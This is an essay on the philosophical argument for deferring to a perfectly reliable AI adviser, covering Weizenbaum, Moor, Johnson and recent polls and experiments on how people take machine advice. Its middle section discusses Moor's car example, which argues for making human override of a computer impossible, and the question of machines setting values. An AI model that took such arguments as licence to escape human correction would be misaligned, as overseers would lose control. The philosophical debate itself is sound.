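# The argument for deferring to a perfectly reliable AI adviser, and the objections to it

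## The argument and where it comes from

The argument for deferring to a perfectly reliable AI adviser is a thought experiment in ethics and political philosophy. It imagines an AI whose advice is always correct, in a world where everybody knows this. The AI is right about whether a tumour is malignant, how long a burglar should spend in prison, and whether a country should raise its pension age. Many people think this description is enough to show that we would follow the AI's advice and that we should, because otherwise we would go on making these decisions ourselves and get some of them wrong.

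No perfectly reliable AI adviser exists, but weaker versions of the idea have been around for decades. Whitby's *Computing Machinery and Morality* (2007) pointed to systems that advised on patient care and entitlement to social benefits, and to some that gave medical professionals ethical advice. According to *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023), many scholars are attracted to the idea that a morally competent AI could outperform people, and some cite its efficiency, speed and consistency. Those qualities don't guarantee correct judgements. A system that applied "do not kill" consistently, with no exception for self-defence, would wrongly condemn justified killings. The thought experiment avoids this problem by assuming that the AI is always correct.

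Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI adviser gives correct advice every time.
2. Everyone concerned knows this.
3. Whoever knows that an adviser is always correct would follow its advice, and should.
4. Moral and political questions have correct answers, and the adviser's advice covers them.
5. Therefore moral and political decisions should go to the AI.

Premise 3 combines two claims, that people *would* follow the advice and that they *should*. Experiments can provide evidence about the first, which is a prediction, but they can't settle the second, which is a norm. People might ignore a perfect adviser out of pride, or follow one when they ought to think for themselves.

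Premise 4 requires something that moral advice can be correct about. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) describes moral realists as philosophers who think of moral facts much as they think of mathematical ones, as objective truths that people can discover, but says we have no "moral microscope" to observe them with. This is a problem for premise 2 rather than premise 4, because an adviser's moral answers could all be correct even if nobody could tell. If there are no moral facts at all, the problem is with premise 4 itself, and "always correct" has to mean something weaker when the question is about the burglar, perhaps agreement with what most people would conclude after long reflection.

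There is also a gap just before the conclusion. Premise 3 is about a person following advice, but in line 5 the AI makes the decision. To close the gap, a supporter must add that nothing of value is lost when the person is no longer involved.

The argument is conditional. If such an adviser existed, and people knew it, the decisions should go to it. Someone can accept this and still refuse to hand any decision to an existing machine, so it matters which part of the argument a critic attacks. Susienka, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, grants the accuracy but argues that someone sentenced to life in prison, or refused a life-saving treatment by an insurer, deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake for that particular person. A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog instead rejects the assumption of perfect reliability, arguing that human error has limits we roughly know,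 while a machine can go wrong far more dramatically and less predictably.

If Susienka is right, the objection applies to every machine, however good it gets. The worry about dramatic errors weakens as the technology improves, and it doesn't apply to an adviser that never errs. In conversation, it is easy to slide from one objection to the other. A critic who cannot say what would be wrong with following perfect advice may reply that no advice is perfect, which may well be true but leaves the original question unanswered.

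### Advice, deference, delegation and authority

*Deference* means believing or doing something because it is the adviser's answer, not because one sees the reasons for it. Suppose a judge asks the AI what sentence a burglar should get, and it answers eighteen months. She defers if she imposes that sentence without reading or understanding the AI's reasoning. If she imposes it because she has read the reasoning and finds it convincing, she has used the advice without deferring.

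*Delegation* goes further, because the court hands over the decision itself. The AI fixes the sentence, which takes effect without a judge having to accept it first. *Authority* is a right to give directions that others have a duty to obey. The burglar has to serve his eighteen months because a court with authority imposed them. He would have no duty to serve them just because a passer-by named the same figure, even if the figure was right.

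Deference and obedience are often separate in ordinary life. People defer to weather forecasters without owing them obedience, and drivers must obey a police officer even when he is waving them down the slower road. So even if premise 3 is true, it supports only deference, and a supporter of the argument needs further argument to reach delegation and still more to reach authority. The subject of the deference also matters. Few philosophers mind deferring on a factual question, such as whether the burglar is likely to reoffend, but many are bothered by *moral deference*, which is deference on what is right or wrong. Robert Howell tries to find out why by imagining "Google Morals", a service with a correct answer to every moral query.

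*Reliability* here is the share of an adviser's answers, in a stated domain, that are correct. The domain matters because a perfect record at chess is no evidence of reliability in sentencing. *Verified reliability* is reliability for which users have good evidence. A calculator from a flea market may never have made a mistake, but its buyer has no grounds for trusting it until he has tested it on some sums. Premise 1 is that the adviser is 100 percent reliable, and premise 2 is that people have verified this or know it in some other way. An *idealised adviser* meets both conditions. A real system could meet the first condition but not the second, and its users would then have no more reason to follow it than to follow a lucky guesser.

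### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made his name in 1966 with ELIZA, a fairly simple program that held typed conversations and, in its best-known role, imitated a psychotherapist. He worried about how readily people believed it was intelligent. Ten years later he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a book about what we ought not to hand over to computers. In a passage that Berry (2023) quotes in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum allowed that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may even be "correct". But he held that computers ought not to be given such tasks, because the bases for their decisions would "always and necessarily" be ones that nobody should accept.

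This passage is a starting point for the debate because Weizenbaum's case did not depend on the computer getting the answer wrong. However, he conceded correct answers only in some cases, and put "correct" in quotation marks, while the thought experiment assumes a perfectly reliable adviser.

Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) quotes a longer extract, which contains a further reason. Weizenbaum wrote that the limits on the use of computers are "ultimately statable only in terms of oughts", and that since we do not now have any way of making computers wise, we ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. This fits a little awkwardly with the earlier "always and necessarily", because "now" leaves room for giving such tasks to a wiser machine later. An idealised adviser might well count as wise, at least if wisdom means reliably knowing what to do. In that case, only the claim about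 bases could count against it.

According to Just Tech's short summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a computational activity that people can program, from choosing, which is the product of judgment and takes in things like emotion. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reviewed the book harshly. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied having set any limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He claimed that a computer acquires its knowledge through a different history with the world from a human being's, so its intelligence must remain alien to ours over a certain range of human affairs.

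The test case was psychotherapy. McCarthy could see no objection to a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what the patient loses by it. He feared that patients of a machine would learn to regard themselves as mere objects. He also did not believe that people need "expert" guidance on moral questions at all. If he was right about that, nobody would need an idealised adviser there, though it is the area where the argument for deference is most ambitious.

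The lobotomy comparison is a weaker objection to an idealised adviser than it seems. If machine therapy damages a patient's idea of what a person is, that harm counts against the therapy, and an adviser that is always correct would send the patient to a human therapist instead. The example therefore shows that perfect advice might sometimes be not to use machines, but it doesn't show that anyone should ignore the advice. To show that, Weizenbaum needs the stronger claim that a decision made on the wrong basis is unacceptable even when nothing bad comes of it, which he asserted more than he argued for.

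Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist, tried to supply the missing argument so that he could examine it. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, boiled the book down to three propositions:

- Treating people as less than "whole persons", or causing others to treat them so, is wrong.
- Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience language cannot describe.
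- Therefore it is wrong to set computers to tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan thought the opening proposition was much harder to apply than it looks, since we sometimes want institutions to treat us as anonymous units, as when we vote. He also thought it was not enough to show that computers lack some human capacities. Taken to its limit, that argument implies that we should choose the worst human decision-maker over the best possible program. He preferred to ask who is using the program. By a criterion he drew from Weizenbaum's own book, a competent manager understands the basis for the program's decisions and remains able and willing to override it.

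A manager like that never strictly defers. Keeping the option to override is a sensible rule for fallible programs, but it is odd with a perfectly reliable adviser, because every override that changes the decision makes it worse.

### Moor's reply

The fullest early answer to Weizenbaum came from James Moor, a Dartmouth College philosopher who later edited the journal *Minds and Machines* (Dartmouth, *Remembering James Moor, Trailblazing Scholar in the Philosophy of Computing*, 2024). In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), Moor wanted to avoid both "computerphilia" and "computerphobia", and he proposed treating most of the dispute as an empirical question.

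Moor first had to show that computers make decisions at all. In a narrow sense, deciding is just arriving at a course of action, as when someone picks a card during a card trick. In a broad sense, it includes finding the options, weighing them and selecting one on the strength of the comparison. Moor used Arthur Samuel's checkers program as an example of deciding in the broad sense, to counter the sceptic's claim that computers decide only in the way a tossed coin does. Exploring every path through a game would involve perhaps 10^40 choices of moves, which at three choices per nanosecond would take 10^21 centuries, so the program could not calculate the winning line. Instead, it looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a polynomial whose terms stood for configurations of pieces and squares. It adjusted the weights on those terms by playing many games, some of them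 against itself, and improved until it beat a champion. Moor added that deciding does not require conscious thought, since drivers make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

Moor also distinguished the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. Many people may be able to make presidential decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to make them, and that power comes from an election. People can also give decision-making power to a computer, but as Moor wrote, "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control." The distinction matters for the thought experiment because premises 1 and 2 are only about ability.

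Moor thought that how able computers are is an empirical question, which people can investigate task by task. Logic sets some limits. For example, no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever halt. Moor did not find this a strong objection, because people cannot do it either, and what matters is how computers compare with people. The limit does restrict premise 1 slightly. If the idealised adviser is a computer, it can be "always correct" only if it leaves some questions unanswered.

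In 1979 Moor thought that, for most kinds of decision, no one knew whether computers would ever match people. He criticised Herbert Simon and Allen Newell for going beyond the evidence when they announced in 1958 that machines would "in the visible future" handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind. He made the same criticism of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought significant further progress extremely unlikely.

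Moor named two sorts of evidence for judging a decision maker, the record of decisions and the justifications given for them, and said that their weight depends on the kind of decision. Under *clear standards*, as in betting on horses, we can classify every decision, or series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. We can judge a bettor by how often he picks winners, and his explanations hardly matter. Under *fuzzy standards*, as in choosing a career or marking essays, at least some decisions are hard to classify. We can judge a professor's marking by the reasons given for each grade, since we can't count the correct and incorrect grades. Most real decisions fall between these extremes.

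Moor's example of a computer working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It had over 200 rules, each linking preconditions to a conclusion, and could show a doctor which considerations led to its recommendation. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its therapies acceptable in 75 percent of cases. That figure measures agreement with the experts, who did not always agree with one another about the correct therapy.

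The contrast between clear and fuzzy standards raises a problem for premise 2. Where standards are clear, people can learn that an adviser is reliable by counting how often it is right, without understanding any of its answers, so deference has a role. Moral and political questions mostly have fuzzy standards, and on Moor's account, confidence in an adviser on such questions has to come largely from checking its justifications. But a person who has checked the justification for an answer and found it good sees the reasons and no longer needs to defer. A supporter of the argument can reply that people might check a sample of the justifications and trust the rest. That seems fair, although it assumes that the cases people can follow are a good guide to the ones they can't.

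Moor used this framework to answer Weizenbaum, whom he took to be treating the computer as an outsider to human affairs. He thought this confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. An informed outsider can be an excellent judge. A visiting physician may know more about a community's illnesses than anybody who lives there, and a computer can be very good at treating infections without ever having one. Moor said that "bases" could mean either the machine's internal workings or the justifications it offers, and that Weizenbaum had not shown that people must always find them unacceptable in either sense. A computer might conceivably support its judgments with detailed legal precedents and a superb theory of justice. Perhaps none ever will, but that is not a necessary truth.

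This reply works against "always and necessarily", but it may miss part of what bothered Weizenbaum. "Basis" could also mean the life from which a decision-maker judges. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, an essay from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that we know torture is wrong partly because we have felt pain, and that a computer without experience could have only superficial knowledge of the same fact. The essay's objection is explicitly not that the computer would make worse decisions, so neither precedents nor a perfect record would answer it. This leaves open whether the objection is a good reason to reject a correct decision. Moor would have wanted to know what goes wrong for anyone when the decision is correct and the justification is sound.

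His empiricism also led him to argue that "the computer says so" should carry no weight until people have rigorously tested the computer's competence. He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer has decided to lay off 20 percent of employees, when it has only listed the 20 percent with the least seniority.

### The three dubious maxims

Moor asked whether some decisions should be off limits to computers even if they become competent at a wide range of important ones. He considered three rules that sound plausible and rejected all of them.

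The rule that computers should never make decisions that humans *want* to make has some merit. A computer that decided which shoe you put on first would be a meaningless intrusion, however good its choices. But people may also want to make medical decisions, and Moor saw a powerful moral argument for letting a computer make those if it did so far better and saved many lives.

We also should not reserve for ourselves every decision that humans can make more competently than AI. Some factory work and long space voyages are so boring or dangerous that it might be better to accept somewhat worse decisions from AI and spare people the work.

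Moor found the maxim that computers should never make decisions which humans *cannot override* the most reasonable of those he considered, given how many science fiction stories end with computers in charge. But he challenged it with an example about cars. Suppose that human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year and injure hundreds of thousands. When computers drive, these numbers drop substantially and traffic moves more efficiently, but whenever people override the computer, the accident rate soars. Moor argued that there would then be a persuasive case for making it impossible, at least practically speaking, for people to override the computer.

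Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the computer would crash on 10 of every 10,000 trips and that people take the wheel on 500. They are quite good at spotting trouble and prevent 5 of the 10 crashes. The other 495 interventions are on trips that would have gone fine, and if people crash on only 2 percent of these, they cause about 10 accidents. That makes about 15 crashes with the override and 10 without it, so removing it saves lives overall, even though some people die whom it would have saved. An idealised adviser makes no mistakes, so overriding it can only do harm or make no difference.

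The example is less decisive for real machines, because it assumes that the past accident rate is all we need to know. An override partly protects against failures that have not happened yet, and Moor warned that a program can perform well in general and still contain hidden bugs. Overriding one of a machine's decisions also differs from taking away its power to decide. Passengers who can't grab the wheel in traffic may still be able to vote next year to take the system off the roads. Moor's car example supports giving up the power to override single decisions but not the power to remove the machine, which his own conclusions require people to keep. He wrote that computers cause things but are not legally or morally responsible for them, and that one cannot sue a computer. Humans therefore have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent the machine is, how anyone has demonstrated that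 competence, and why it is better to use a machine than a person. He worried that economic pressure would discourage them from asking. Arthur Kuflik later developed this responsibility into a duty of periodic review.

A slide from an IBM presentation the same year, reproduced in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), states that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. Moor thought this lack of accountability was a reason for people to stay watchful, but not a reason to forbid delegating decisions to computers.

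Moor rejected each of the three rules by describing a case in which breaking it has far better consequences. He was open about relying on consequences, and recommended that we regard computer decision-making "instrumentally", as a means to our goals. A reader who thinks that consequences settle such questions will find the cases convincing. Weizenbaum did not think so, which is why the two can seem not to address each other's arguments.

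### The exception, and Johnson's objection to it

The one thing Moor did forbid was letting computers decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. By basic values he meant things like human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. We judge everything else by these norms, and by definition have no further norms for judging them. He argued that since we want computers to work for our ends, we should not let them change those ends, for example by promoting computer welfare at the expense of human welfare. He thought we would lose little by this ban, because our basic values stay fairly constant and we rarely decide to change them.

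A supporter of the argument for deference will find this exception arbitrary. If there are correct answers about basic values, and the adviser is known to have them, why should we insist on our own, which may be mistaken, as people's views on slavery have been? The best reply on Moor's behalf uses his own account of competence. We need a standard to test a decision-maker, and when the decision is about our basic values, we have no further standard to use. An adviser that recommended a new ultimate value might be right, but we couldn't tell it from one that had gone badly wrong. On this reading, the exception is an objection to premise 2 for questions about basic values only, and it doesn't affect premises 1 and 4. It also allows a computer to offer arguments about values, so long as people make the decisions.

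The claim that basic values stay constant is weaker. In *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor (1985) wrote that computing gives us new possibilities for acting, so that "new values emerge" and old ones have to be reconsidered. His example was the value our culture now places on software, which is hardly a basic value in the earlier paper's sense. But new possibilities do force people to rank old values differently, and the 1979 ban covers priorities as well as values.

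Moor concluded that computers should never choose human values and goals. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, had co-edited a 1985 anthology that included Moor's paper (Joho the Blog, *Computer Ethics 1985*). In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Johnson (2025) argues that it is not possible to keep computers from choosing values and goals, because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined in computer decision-making.

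An ordinary hiring decision makes the objection plausible. *Owning Decisions* (2024) describes Susan, a recruiter with one job and many applicants. She strives for gender balance and diversity but occasionally puts team spirit or specialist skills first. She likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. To rank the applicants for her, a computer would have to weigh diversity against skill, and diligence against work-life balance. Whatever fixes those weights sets priorities among values, even though people would not normally call this a decision about basic values. The same is true of Moor's own car example, since a computer that drives must continually trade speed against safety.

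Moor could answer that people should set the weights and leave the computer to apply them. This works in some cases, such as when a transport ministry can state how much delay it will accept to avoid one injury and engineers can build in that figure. It works badly for Susan, whose priorities change with the applicant and who probably could not write them down. The obvious alternative is to let the computer learn the weights, as Samuel's checkers program did. That program could find which weights helped it win because the rules of checkers define winning. Hiring has no agreed equivalent, so the choice of weights largely determines what counts as a good outcome.

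So Johnson's objection gets weaker, and Moor's exception stronger, as standards become clearer. Moor can still leave the most general ends to people, since nobody has to let a computer decide whether suffering is bad. It is much harder to reserve priorities among ends for people, because decisions that look merely technical involve them too.

None of this refutes the argument for the idealised adviser. An adviser that was correct about everything would also be correct about the weights, and supporters of the argument could take Johnson's point as a reason to defer on values as well as on facts and means. His point does weaken the compromise of leaving facts and means to the machine while keeping the values for ourselves. Someone who lets an AI choose a job candidate or a prison sentence has already deferred to it morally to some extent, even if nobody asked it a moral question.

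## Whether people would accept the advice

Premise 3 includes the prediction that people who knew an adviser was always correct would follow its advice. Many researchers have studied how people respond to advice from machines, using different measures. Pollsters ask what people would be willing to accept. Psychologists often ask people to rate how trustworthy an adviser is, and some also check whether its advice changes anyone's judgment. These measures can give conflicting results, even for the same person. For example, a judge might tell a pollster that machines should have no say in sentencing, rate the court's AI as unreliable, and still give a burglar a sentence closer to the AI's figure than she would have chosen alone.

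### What people say they would accept

In 2021 IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about replacing some of their politicians with AI. Lechterman reports in *The Perfect Politician* that 51 percent of Europeans supported the idea, as did over 75 percent of Chinese respondents, 40 percent of Americans and 31 percent of Britons. The title of IE University's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, exaggerates the question. According to a news article, *Survey most Europeans favour replacing lawmakers with artificial intelligence*, the proposal was to reduce the number of lawmakers and give the freed seats to an AI with access to respondents' data.

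The European majority was small and varied by country. NBC Washington reported 59 percent in favour in Italy, but 54 percent against in Germany and 56 percent against in the Netherlands. If the 2,769 respondents were divided evenly among the countries, each country had about 250, with a margin of error of about six points. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) described an earlier IE University poll in which only a quarter of Europeans preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions. But that question was worded differently, so we shouldn't conclude that support doubled in two years.

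The bigger problem here is that the 2021 proposal did not specify how good the AI would be. Oscar Jonsson, one of the researchers, linked the result to a general feeling that politics is getting worse and that politicians are to blame. Someone who feels that way might support giving seats to an AI without thinking it especially reliable.

Newer polls have similar limits. In autumn 2025, Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group, polled 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 (*41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*). Giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions was supported by 41 percent and opposed by 49 percent. Another question found that 36 percent would let it determine what rights people have, which comes close to the choice of basic values that Moor wanted to keep from computers. The policy question,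 as quoted by The Washington Times (2025), began "If AI continues to improve", so respondents were asked about an improved AI rather than a perfect one.

In a Collective Intelligence Project poll of 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The project's annual review, *Democracy and AI*, gives 58 percent for a version about local representatives, so I wouldn't rely on either number.

 

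According to the same review, only 28 percent would let an AI overrule existing laws or officials whenever it calculated that doing so would bring better results. People can evidently think a machine would decide better without wanting to give it authority.

Two surveys come closer to the thought experiment, because their questions ask people to assume that the machine is good. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 US adults whether they would rely on an AI tool, a human, or both to read medical scans "if it were proven" that the AI was more accurate than a human. Three percent chose the AI alone, 14 percent the human alone, and 81 percent both.

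The 81 percent may be reasonable. Suppose the AI misses 5 tumours in 100 and a radiologist misses 10. If they tend to miss different ones, using both could catch tumours that the AI would have missed. This reason for adding a human disappears if the AI never misses anything, so the same people might answer differently about a perfectly reliable adviser. The 14 percent are harder to explain, since they preferred the reader described in the question as less accurate. Perhaps they didn't believe that description, or wanted something from a doctor besides accuracy.

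In the other survey, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), 90 percent of respondents preferred a human boss to "a flawless AI". Quinnipiac, whose question didn't mention flawlessness, found that 80 percent of Americans would be unwilling to work under an AI supervisor. The polls asked different populations different questions, but describing the AI as flawless doesn't seem to have persuaded many people. Both questions were about authority, though, and someone could refuse to take orders from a perfect AI but still be happy to ask it for advice.

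People's stated views of AI also only roughly predict how they use it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51 percent had used AI to research topics they were curious about, but only 21 percent thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time.

### Algorithm aversion

Experiments can test whether people follow a machine that they have seen perform well. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described *algorithm aversion*. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarises their finding that people discounted an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than humans. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) cites a 2018 follow-up by the same researchers, which found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

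People rejected the better adviser because they saw it make errors. An idealised adviser makes none, so this is weaker evidence against premise 3 than it first appears. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that the reluctance might come from a desire for perfect predictions and a low tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes. If that is the whole explanation, people who judge a machine harshly when it is right 90 percent of the time might accept one that is always right.

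However, correct advice can look like a mistake. A doctor may be right to recommend an operation that 95 percent of patients survive, even if the patient then dies. On moral questions, people have little to compare the advice with except their own opinion, so an adviser that disagrees with them will seem wrong. An adviser that is always correct would presumably disagree with everybody sometimes. Premise 2 avoids this problem by assuming that people know the adviser is right even then, but no participant in an experiment has been in that position.

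In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported *algorithm appreciation*, the opposite of algorithm aversion. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes this as being more likely to follow identical advice when it comes from an algorithm than from a person, often with little idea of how the algorithm works. The same paper notes that aversion is often stronger among experts in the relevant field. If that holds for judges and doctors, whose decisions the argument would hand over to the AI, they may be the slowest to accept its advice.

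Two large meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, have tried to explain the conflict. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average, responding about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourably to it than to the alternative (Cohen's *d* = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a random person responding to an AI would be less favourable than a random person responding to the alternative about 56 times in 100. According to the paper, the aversion also depends strongly on context and is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

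The other, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), proposes that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than humans at the task and think the task does not need a personal approach. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers had coders rate both features for more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, and the results fit the proposal. People tended to prefer AI for jobs like forecasting sales. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, co-author Jackson Lu says that aversion occurs when either condition fails.

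This is a more serious difficulty for premise 3 than the original finding about errors. A perfect record would satisfy the condition about capability, but it wouldn't necessarily persuade someone facing life in prison that his case needs no personal attention. If the framework is right, reluctance could survive perfect reliability in the decisions that matter most to the argument. But this extrapolates from studies of ordinary AI systems, and people might care less about a personal approach if they were certain that the impersonal one gave the right answer.

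### Trust in moral advisers

Simon Myers and Jim Everett looked at moral advice specifically, in four pre-registered studies with 2,604 participants. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* (2025) reports that participants trusted human advisers more than AI ones, even when both gave the same advice.

Participants also trusted both human and AI advisers less when they gave *utilitarian* advice, which aims at the greatest total benefit. Such advice might recommend harming a few people for the greater good, or putting the welfare of many strangers ahead of people closer to home. Participants expected AI to give it more often than humans. This is a problem for supporters of the argument if the correct answers to moral questions are more utilitarian than most people think, because an idealised adviser would then lose trust by giving them.

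Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human. Agreeing on particular cases is one of the few ways an ordinary person can build confidence in a moral adviser, and here it did less to build it when the adviser was a machine.

These are findings about trust ratings, however, and it turns out that people can rate an adviser poorly and still do what it recommends.

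### Whether the advice changes people's minds

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave British participants everyday dilemmas. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then discover you could get $300 online. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

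In the first study, 189 participants read short passages of advice, all written by the language model GPT-4o. Some believed the advice came from ChatGPT, others from Frederick Shields, "who holds a PhD in philosophy". People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100), but the supposed source made no detectable difference to how much the advice changed their answers.

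The paper describes the two advisers as equally persuasive, which slightly overstates the data. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 11 points on the difference between them, nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself, so either adviser could have a moderate advantage. The study does show that the adviser people rated as less trustworthy still influenced them.

The second study is more relevant to premise 3 because it varied the adviser's record. The researchers asked 490 people to help test an experimental system called AdviceAI, which gave half of them sensible answers to practice questions and the other half useless ones. One participant, who asked about teammates not doing their share, was told to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. Everyone then read a sensible passage of advice about a dilemma they had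 already answered.

Participants noticed the difference in quality, rating the good adviser's practice answers at 38 and the bad adviser's at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. They also gave the good adviser higher trust ratings and said they would be more willing to follow it. But an adviser's record made no detectable difference to how much they changed their answers. Selfish advice moved people almost 18 points towards the selfish option in both groups. When the altruistic advice is included, the bad adviser had slightly more influence, though the margin of error allows for a good record having added up to about 5 points.

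A record of perfect advice might still have an effect. Participants saw only a few practice answers, and the final advice was sensible in both groups, so they may have judged it on its merits. The third study tested that explanation. AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to 663 people and gave them either good reasons, no reasons beyond a neutral restatement of the dilemma, or absurd reasons. One absurd reason was that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

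Landes and colleagues found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between recommendations with good reasons and those with none. A recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, while one with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. The researchers had not predicted this backfire effect and advise caution about it. They conclude that people decide whether to defer one answer at a time, accepting a recommendation if it "seems good enough" and contains no obvious warning signs.

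The conclusion is plausible, but the third study had no group that answered twice without receiving advice, so some of the shift after a bare recommendation might have come from participants reconsidering the dilemma. If Landes and colleagues are right, people can defer without believing that the adviser is reliable. This gives only limited support to premise 3, which predicts that people will follow advice *because* they know it is correct, since these participants followed it without knowing that.

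### When the advice is hard to accept

A decent person might choose either option in the laptop dilemma. An idealised adviser would matter most when people found its answer hard to accept, and a study from June 2026 comes closer to that situation. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which a participant hears other people confidently give wrong answers before giving their own.

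The researchers, at a Sberbank laboratory in Moscow, gave 165 people 18 dilemmas, mostly about sacrificing one life to save several. A control group answered alone. Some participants heard answers from six actors on a video call. Others heard answers from a supposed AI, which was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice, with or without a sentence or two of justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answers they heard went against generally accepted moral norms.

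The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and the AI that gave only answers influenced them much less. On the study's index, where a lower score meant more conformity, the averages were 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without them. The paper's account of this index is confusing, because it says that the baseline came from the control group, in which case a low score should mean that people resisted the advice. The interviews fit the researchers' interpretation, but the numbers deserve some caution until somebody repeats the study.

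Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the group facing a human majority, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with under 3 percent in either AI group. Many people evidently went along with the actors to avoid standing out. They had no such reason to go along with a machine, and one participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me?"

Reasons mattered in Moscow but made no detectable difference to the British participants, perhaps because the Moscow answers themselves made people doubt the AI. Several people who heard those answers without reasons decided that the AI had not been trained enough. A justification may have made the same answers look like the result of thought. The life-and-death subject matter probably doesn't explain the difference. Landes and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Sebastian Krügel and others, in which adding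 a justification to advice about a sacrificial dilemma made no difference.

If so, an idealised adviser whose correct answer was shocking might need to give reasons before people would accept it. But a bad adviser can give persuasive reasons too. Reasons helped the Moscow AI win people over to answers that the researchers had chosen because they were contrary to accepted norms.

### Asking for advice and handing over the decision

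The reasons advisers give also affect which ones people choose to consult. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the US and UK, then built three AI advisers for each person. One of the eight dilemmas was a choice between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the first adviser recommended the party because going would show care for the friend. The second also recommended the party, but because going would strengthen the participant's reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

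Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. It received 40 percent of choices, against 31 percent for the adviser that matched them on both values and decision and 29 percent for the one that matched them only on the decision. This seems to support Weizenbaum's view that the basis of a decision matters as well as the answer, but matching reasons made no detectable difference when two advisers both recommended the decision that fitted a participant's values. People may have been looking for a fresh perspective from someone who cared about the same things, which is a good reason to consult an adviser but is different from deferring to one.

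The "right" decision here was the one each person seemed to favour, which the researchers inferred from the questionnaire. They did not treat either option as objectively correct. A participant who valued friendship highly might still have wanted to skip the party. The results show how appealing people found different advisers, but little about whether they would follow one they knew to be correct.

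Its other main result is that participants were less willing to delegate to an adviser than to consult one. They considered new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, and could refuse to use any of the advisers. They refused in 12 percent of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27 percent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 percent when it would act on their behalf. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so those two rates can be fairly compared, but the drafting tasks were different. People might therefore accept a perfect adviser's advice and still reject the argument's conclusion that they should defer to it.

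### What a direct test would need

None of these studies gave participants an adviser that they knew to be perfect. Researchers could get fairly close in a field with clear standards. For example, they could let people check an adviser's answers to arithmetic problems, vary its accuracy from 80 to 100 percent, and see whether reliance jumps at the top of the range. The result might not carry over to prison sentences, where there is no agreed answer key to show that an adviser's record is perfect. Researchers could avoid that difficulty by telling participants to suppose that a moral adviser is perfect, but they would then be measuring stated willingness, which was a poor guide to behaviour in the AdviceAI experiment.

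The prediction in premise 3 is therefore still untested. But the evidence counts against the simpler assumption behind it, that acceptance rises and falls with reliability. People were influenced by an adviser that had just recommended interpretive dance, and 14 percent of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll said they would rely solely on a human even if an AI had proved more accurate. A supporter can reply that people would behave differently if they were certain the adviser was reliable. That may be true, but it is a conjecture, because no one has been in that situation.

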